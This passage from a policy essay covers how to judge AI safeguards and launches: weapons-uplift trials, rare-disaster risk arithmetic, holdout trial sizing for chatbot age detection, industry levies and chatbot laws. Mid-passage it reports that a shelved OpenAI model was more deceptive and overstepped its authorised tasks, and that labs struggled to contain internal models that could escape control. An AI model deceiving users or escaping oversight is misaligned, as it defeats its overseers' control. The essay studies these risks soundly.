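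The trial also used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It is unclear whether they can also help experts make new ones, and a trial with undergraduates could not measure that risk. Anthropic is particularly worried about governments, since US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active weapons programmes.

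For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran an exercise in which participants worked on difficult scientific problems with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because it relies on estimates and opinions, but it concerns the model being judged and more dangerous users.

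Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result *would* have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance. His first point is more damaging, because almost any score can count as a pass if nobody knows beforehand what would count as failure.

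### Why a good average can hide a disaster

Every case has about the same weight in a laboratory trial or a count of blocked requests. That works for measuring spending on bets or hours on Instagram, but not when one case out of millions could do more harm than all the others together.

Suppose releasing a model to the public saves 2,000 lives a year, perhaps through faster medical research, but also adds a small chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people.

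| Added chance of disaster each year | Expected deaths a year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 1,800 lives saved |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | None |
| 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 18,000 lives lost |

Selling the model would save lives overall if the first row is right, but it would be a terrible idea if the last row is. Because such a disaster would be rare, years without one would not show which row is right.

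A safeguard that removes 90 percent of the risk moves the model up by one row. Whether that is enough depends on the row the model started from, so the safeguard's success rate is not enough to judge the case. It also matters whom the safeguard fails to stop. If it stops 999 people out of 1,000 but the one it misses is the only one with a laboratory, it has reduced the risk very little.

Small risks from separate launch decisions can also add up. If AI companies together launched 30 models a year, and each launch had a one-in-5,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 6 percent. Each company could still truthfully say that its own launch was very unlikely to cause one.

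Fable's safeguards deserve different verdicts in cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, most failures are visible and repairable. The government, Amazon and Anthropic dealt with one in less than three weeks, and the published evidence makes a reasonable case for the release. In biology, a single failure could be irreversible. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which frustrated many harmless users but was a sensible way to treat a risk it couldn't measure. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85 percent in August while still barring work in areas such as virology. That may have been right too, since most of biology has nothing to do with weapons. But each further relaxation in biology needs stronger evidence than the same step in cybersecurity.

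### Paying for safety, or a licence to build

AI companies argue that selling a well-protected model pays for safety work and raises the standard for everyone else. This argument has some merit. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for people securing free software, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders. Credits give free use of the company's own models, so they cost the company less than their face value and may win customers. After the export controls, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, and called for binding rules for all leading developers. A company with no product on the market would have had less money for this work and probably less influence.

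Critics reply that safeguards become a licence to build more dangerous models. Each successful release brings in money for the next model, and the safeguards make that model easier to justify. The rock climber's chalk works the same way, except that Fable's safeguards also protect people in the meantime. OpenAI gave the critics some support in April, when it wrote that it expected versions of its current safeguards to be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models. This was a forecast about models it had not yet released, and it suited OpenAI's interests. OpenAI also wrote that models in the longer term would need much stronger defences.

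Looking for a case in which a model failed a safety test and the company gave up a sale is more informative than describing the companies' motives, which can't settle this argument for either side.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

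So a safety test can block a sale, even in a fierce race with competitors. But the case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product for OpenAI's customers. A model that served every customer perfectly but occasionally helped one of them attack a stranger would be a harder test of the company's resolve. Anthropic faced something closer to that test when it held back Mythos Preview for two months, since the danger was to outsiders and the model was otherwise very attractive to buyers.

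Anthropic and OpenAI may already be facing the next such decision. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

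Employees are also debating whether companies should keep future models for their own use instead of selling them. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff would still use the model, perhaps to build its successor, and it could still escape their control or be stolen. Customers and regulators would also know less about it than about a model on sale.

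## Setting the evidence and conditions before approval

People outside OpenAI and Anthropic have had to judge both companies' safeguards from launch announcements, leaks and their own tests. A regulator, a company board or a lab's safety team can demand better evidence while it can still refuse approval. It can approve, reject or postpone, and its decision on the safety measure can differ from its decision on the product.

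### The file to request

The table shows what a reviewer could request from the company that wants to launch age detection together with a companion mode.

| Request | An answer that settles little | An answer worth having |
|---|---|---|
| The offering | "We are making our chatbot safer" | Every product, market and customer group whose launch relies on age detection |
| The baseline | "Harm would be higher without age detection" | Dated launch plans, and expected harm with neither, with age detection alone and with both |
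| Expected growth | "We expect modest growth" | The forecast in the company's own budget, next to the break-even growth |
| Uptake among those at risk | The share of all users who have the tool | The share of serious harm that the tool reaches |
| Error rates | "Our detector is 90 percent accurate" | Teenagers missed and adults wrongly restricted, by age and language |
| Outcomes | The number of warnings shown | Serious harm per user and in total, including among people who left |
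| Outside checks | A summary by the company | A named outsider who can see the underlying data |

Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to misread. If a tenth of users are under 18, software that classifies everyone as an adult is 90 percent accurate but protects no minors. The share of teenagers missed is a better figure, but it doesn't show how the misses vary by age. A detector that misses 12 percent of teenagers might miss 20 percent of the older half and 4 percent of the younger half, or the reverse, which would be much worse.

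A company that fears refusal may forecast too few new users, while one that wants credit for its product's benefits may forecast too many, as JUUL did. The reviewer should calculate both the benefits and the harms from a single forecast, preferably the one the company used for its budget.

If an important item is missing, approval should usually wait until it is supplied. The offering should be rejected if the company's own figures put growth above break-even and the benefits don't clearly make up for the added harm.

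### Choosing a study

A holdout gives the strongest evidence because chance decides who gets the change. For a package of age detection and a companion mode, three groups work better than two. One gets nothing new, one gets age detection alone, and one gets both. Comparing the first two groups shows what age detection does, and comparing the last two shows what the companion mode adds. A fourth group that gets the companion mode without age detection would be informative but hard to justify.

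A holdout, however, follows only people who already have accounts, so it misses everybody who joins because of the advertising. It can measure harm per use and use per person but not the number of new users, which may determine whether total harm falls.

A company can measure that growth with a staggered launch, introducing the package in some regions months before others and comparing sign-ups and harm across whole regions. The order should be random, since a company that chooses it may start where it expects the least trouble. The main weakness is the small number of regions. Ten million users in 20 regions provide closer to 20 comparisons than ten million. The study of Philip Morris's advertisements for parents had the same problem.

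A before-and-after comparison is the weakest of the three designs, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. The outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens had this problem, because OpenAI had just replaced ChatGPT's main models. Several measurements before the launch help by showing whether harm was already rising or falling. Even then, the comparison is convincing only when the change is large and sudden.

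### How many users a trial needs

Say that 1 in 10,000 users has a serious crisis each year, and the company hopes its safeguard will cut that by 20 percent. If p₁ is the rate without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

users. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the safeguard does nothing, the trial will still report a difference 5 percent of the time, counting differences in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent *power*, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ at 0.0001 and p₂ at 0.00008, n is about 3.5 million. Roughly 350 people in the group without the safeguard would have a crisis, compared with 280 in the group with it.

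| What the trial looks for | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| A 50 percent fall in an event that affects 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| A 20 percent fall in the same event | 3.5 million |
| A 10 percent fall in the same event | 15 million |
| A 20 percent fall in a warning sign that affects 1 in 100 | 35,000 |

Low uptake makes a trial much harder. If the safeguard reaches only half of the harm, a 20 percent fall becomes a 10 percent fall, and each group needs four times as many users. A shorter trial also needs more users. Only about a quarter as many people would have a crisis in three months as in a year, so a three-month trial would need about 14 million users in each group.

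ChatGPT has enough users for any of these trials, but a company with a million users does not. If that company runs a small trial and finds no difference, it learns very little. Small companies could pool their trials, or a regulator could cap the number of people who get the offering until there is better evidence.

### Using earlier warning signs

A trial can be much smaller if it looks for something that often comes before a crisis, such as conversations that regularly run past 2 a.m. or failed attempts to cut down. But the sign can improve while the harm stays the same. Lower tar ratings did little for smokers' health, and Paf's prompts got more customers to set deposit limits without a detectable effect on their losses.

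Warning signs are therefore better for stopping a launch than for approving one. If late-night use doubles among people with the companion mode, the company should pause without waiting to count crises. A drop in late-night use is mildly encouraging, but the company still has to count crises before approving the launch.

Both groups also need the same method of counting crises. A safeguard that recognises crises more often will make them look more common in the company's records, even if it prevents some of them. Surveys or hospital records avoid this problem, though surveys are too small to catch very rare events.

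### Is it fair to withhold a protection?

A holdout leaves some people without a safeguard that might have helped them. In the trial with 3.5 million users per group, about 70 people would have a crisis that the safeguard could have prevented if it works as hoped. But skipping the trial can do more harm. Among 100 million users, 10,000 have a crisis each year, and a company that wrongly believes its safeguard works may never look for one that would prevent 2,000 of those crises.

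The company can make the holdout smaller. If ten users get the safeguard for every one who doesn't, the holdout needs only about 2.1 million people for the same statistical power. An independent committee can review the results partway through and end the trial early if the benefit is already clear. The company can also test a prompt or default setting while leaving the tool available to everyone, as Paf did, although this will understate the tool's effect on people who use it.

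Companies should not run holdout tests, which withhold a safeguard from some users, on protections such as a crisis hotline for suicidal teenagers. These tests are easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the safeguard works, or when the company can't give it to everyone at once anyway.

These objections hardly apply to the offering, because holding back a companion mode delays people's access to a product, as every gradual launch does.

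### Conditions for a launch

The company should launch age detection on its own, before the companion mode. Over six months, it would learn how many teenagers the software misses without exposing any of them to the companion mode. It would also establish the baseline that matters to a regulator, which is 60 cases a year in the original example.

Before seeing any results, the company should also write down which result would stop the offering. OpenAI never published such a standard for adult mode. The plan should also name one main outcome, because a company that measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless safeguard has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement, which it could then announce.

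Triggers for withdrawal need similar care, because small numbers vary by chance. If a companion mode normally leads to 25 serious cases a quarter, a trigger set at 26 would go off in about 45 percent of quarters even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. A trigger set at 35 would go off in only about 3 percent of such quarters and would almost certainly catch a doubling of the rate. But it would have only about an even chance of catching a 40 percent rise in any one quarter, so the company should also watch the yearly total. Other triggers can be simpler, such as age detection failing for more than a day or missing too many teenagers in a monthly independent test.

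Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt people who have become attached to it, as in the suicide Adler described, so the plan should cover that risk too. Except in an emergency, the company could stop new sign-ups first and give existing users notice and support. It should keep the safety measure on throughout.

The remaining condition is access for outsiders, like the auditor Meta accepted in its settlement with the states. They need to see the results for every group in the trial, the error rates and whatever the company knows about people who left, with users' privacy protected. Approval should lapse if the company cuts off that access.

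### Who should pay for the checking

Independent research costs money, and a company that pays for it can influence what gets studied. Gilmore and colleagues argue that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias and may make it worse. Peer review doesn't solve the problem either, since technically sound research can still distract from a product's harms. They suggest taxing the industry and putting the money into a fund that the industry doesn't run.

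Britain introduced something like this for gambling in April 2025. Licensed companies previously had to contribute to research, education or treatment, but could choose how much, according to the Gambling Commission. Under the compulsory rates listed in the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, roughly what they keep after paying out winnings. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, and some other businesses pay as little as 0.1 percent.

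The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament (Murray, 2025). Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent, or about £24 million, to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public funding body. Gambling companies can no longer punish a critical researcher by giving less.

A compulsory levy doesn't guarantee independent research, so the rules for spending the money need as much attention as the rules for collecting it. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* reported that UKRI's call for a new research centre required partnerships with organisations outside universities, which could include industry. Researchers objected that this undermined the reason for having a levy. The centre that opened in May 2026 is "free from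 industry involvement", according to the University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* (2026).

A levy of 0.1 percent on an AI company with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year. That could pay for a lot of testing, but it wouldn't give researchers the company's records or let them run a holdout. An AI levy would work much better alongside a legal duty to share data.

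### What the law asks of AI chatbots

Most current rules require companies to build particular features or assess particular risks. None of the rules in the table requires a company to show, before launching a new product, that serious harm has fallen.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Features, and a count of crisis referrals |
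| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Features, risk assessments and audits |
| US GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | A ban on AI companions for minors, and disclosure |
| FTC inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Information from companies |
| UK Online Safety Act | Child-safety duties since July 2025 | Risk assessments and protective measures |
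| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Disclosure, and a ban on some harmful manipulation |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service.

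That count is hard to judge without knowing how many people needed a referral. Ten thousand referrals would be excellent if 11,000 people needed one and terrible if 40,000 did. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists two more useful numbers: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. That version also required regular outside audits. The final law contains none of these. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

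The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a stricter bill, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. This was closer to a rule about results, although it concerned what a chatbot might do rather than how many children it hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children using the chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025).

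California went further in 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* reports that OpenAI supported it.

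The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. By default, children receive no push notifications and can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. This would address a complaint about ChatGPT for Teens, which, according to So's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), launched without restricting long-term memory by default.

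The text is weaker than Lecher's report that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must try to notify a parent if it learns that the child has already seriously self-harmed.

The audit is the part of Adam's Law closest to an outcome test. Large companies need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, and the auditor must document how the company tested whether its safeguards work. After the first audit, a company also needs a new one before any substantial change that increases the danger to children, but the company judges that danger in its own risk assessment. CIO Dive reports that California is also creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

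A company can document a test without passing it, and the public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state attorney general can request the full report but must keep it confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of many of the duties.

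The law has other gaps that matter for enabling measures:

- A company that bars children from its chatbot has to check ages and explain how, but it escapes the risk assessment and the audit. An adults-only companion app would therefore owe the state much less evidence, even though its safety for children depends entirely on the age check.
- The two-hour limit covers one company's chatbots, so a teenager can start again on another company's.
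- Nothing requires a company to estimate how many new users a safeguard will bring in.
- The amendment that removes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed start, whereas the replacements begin in July 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1, so there seems to be a gap of six months.

A rule's definitions can leave out whole products. For example, California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes some voice assistants and video-game characters. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A regulator should check which products a rule covers before relying on a company's statement that it complies.

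At the federal level, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) from Hawley's office, but a committee vote is an early step. The House passed a separate package on children's online safety in June, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes its future as unclear. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, some of which cover chatbots,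 and that several senators call the House package "toothless".

The FTC is asking several AI companies about the risks their chatbots pose to children. Its inquiry could uncover evidence that no outsider has seen, but an inquiry doesn't set a standard that a chatbot has to meet.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to those children, including before making any significant change. As passed in 2023, the Act covered search engines and services where users share content with each other, but not some one-to-one chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine. It also bans AI that exploits people's age or other vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban focuses on results, but a regulator may struggle to enforce it before the harm has begun.

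### When proof takes too long

Demanding strict proof can delay protections that would have helped. But Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, warns that many protections don't work. Ambrose argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. But parental controls are often little used, so they need testing too.

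To avoid harmful delay, a company should require more evidence about the offering than about the safeguard. It should be able to launch the safeguard with reasonable evidence that it helps, if people would notice a failure and could undo the damage. It should launch the offering only with good evidence that total harm won't rise with the safeguard in place, or that the benefits justify the rise.

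The consequences of delay support this difference. In the example with 100 million users, delaying a working safeguard by six months would mean 1,000 extra crises, while the same delay to a companion mode would only make adults wait longer for it.

Safeguards still need some scrutiny because they can also do harm. Age checks can expose private documents, and a spending limit may attract gamblers who would otherwise block their payments completely. Setting a review date is usually enough. If the safeguard hasn't shown a benefit by then, the company should change or remove it.

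A product should face a lower bar for approval when it replaces something much worse. Each year that regulators keep a good vape off the market, some people who would have switched keep smoking. A company that wants the lower bar should have to show that its customers are giving up the more harmful product.

A company may also refuse to launch the safeguard without the offering. A regulator that can require the safeguard by law should do so. A regulator without that power has to compare allowing both with allowing neither. In the companion-mode example, it should still reject the package, because 170 people a year are harmed if both launch, compared with 100 if neither does.
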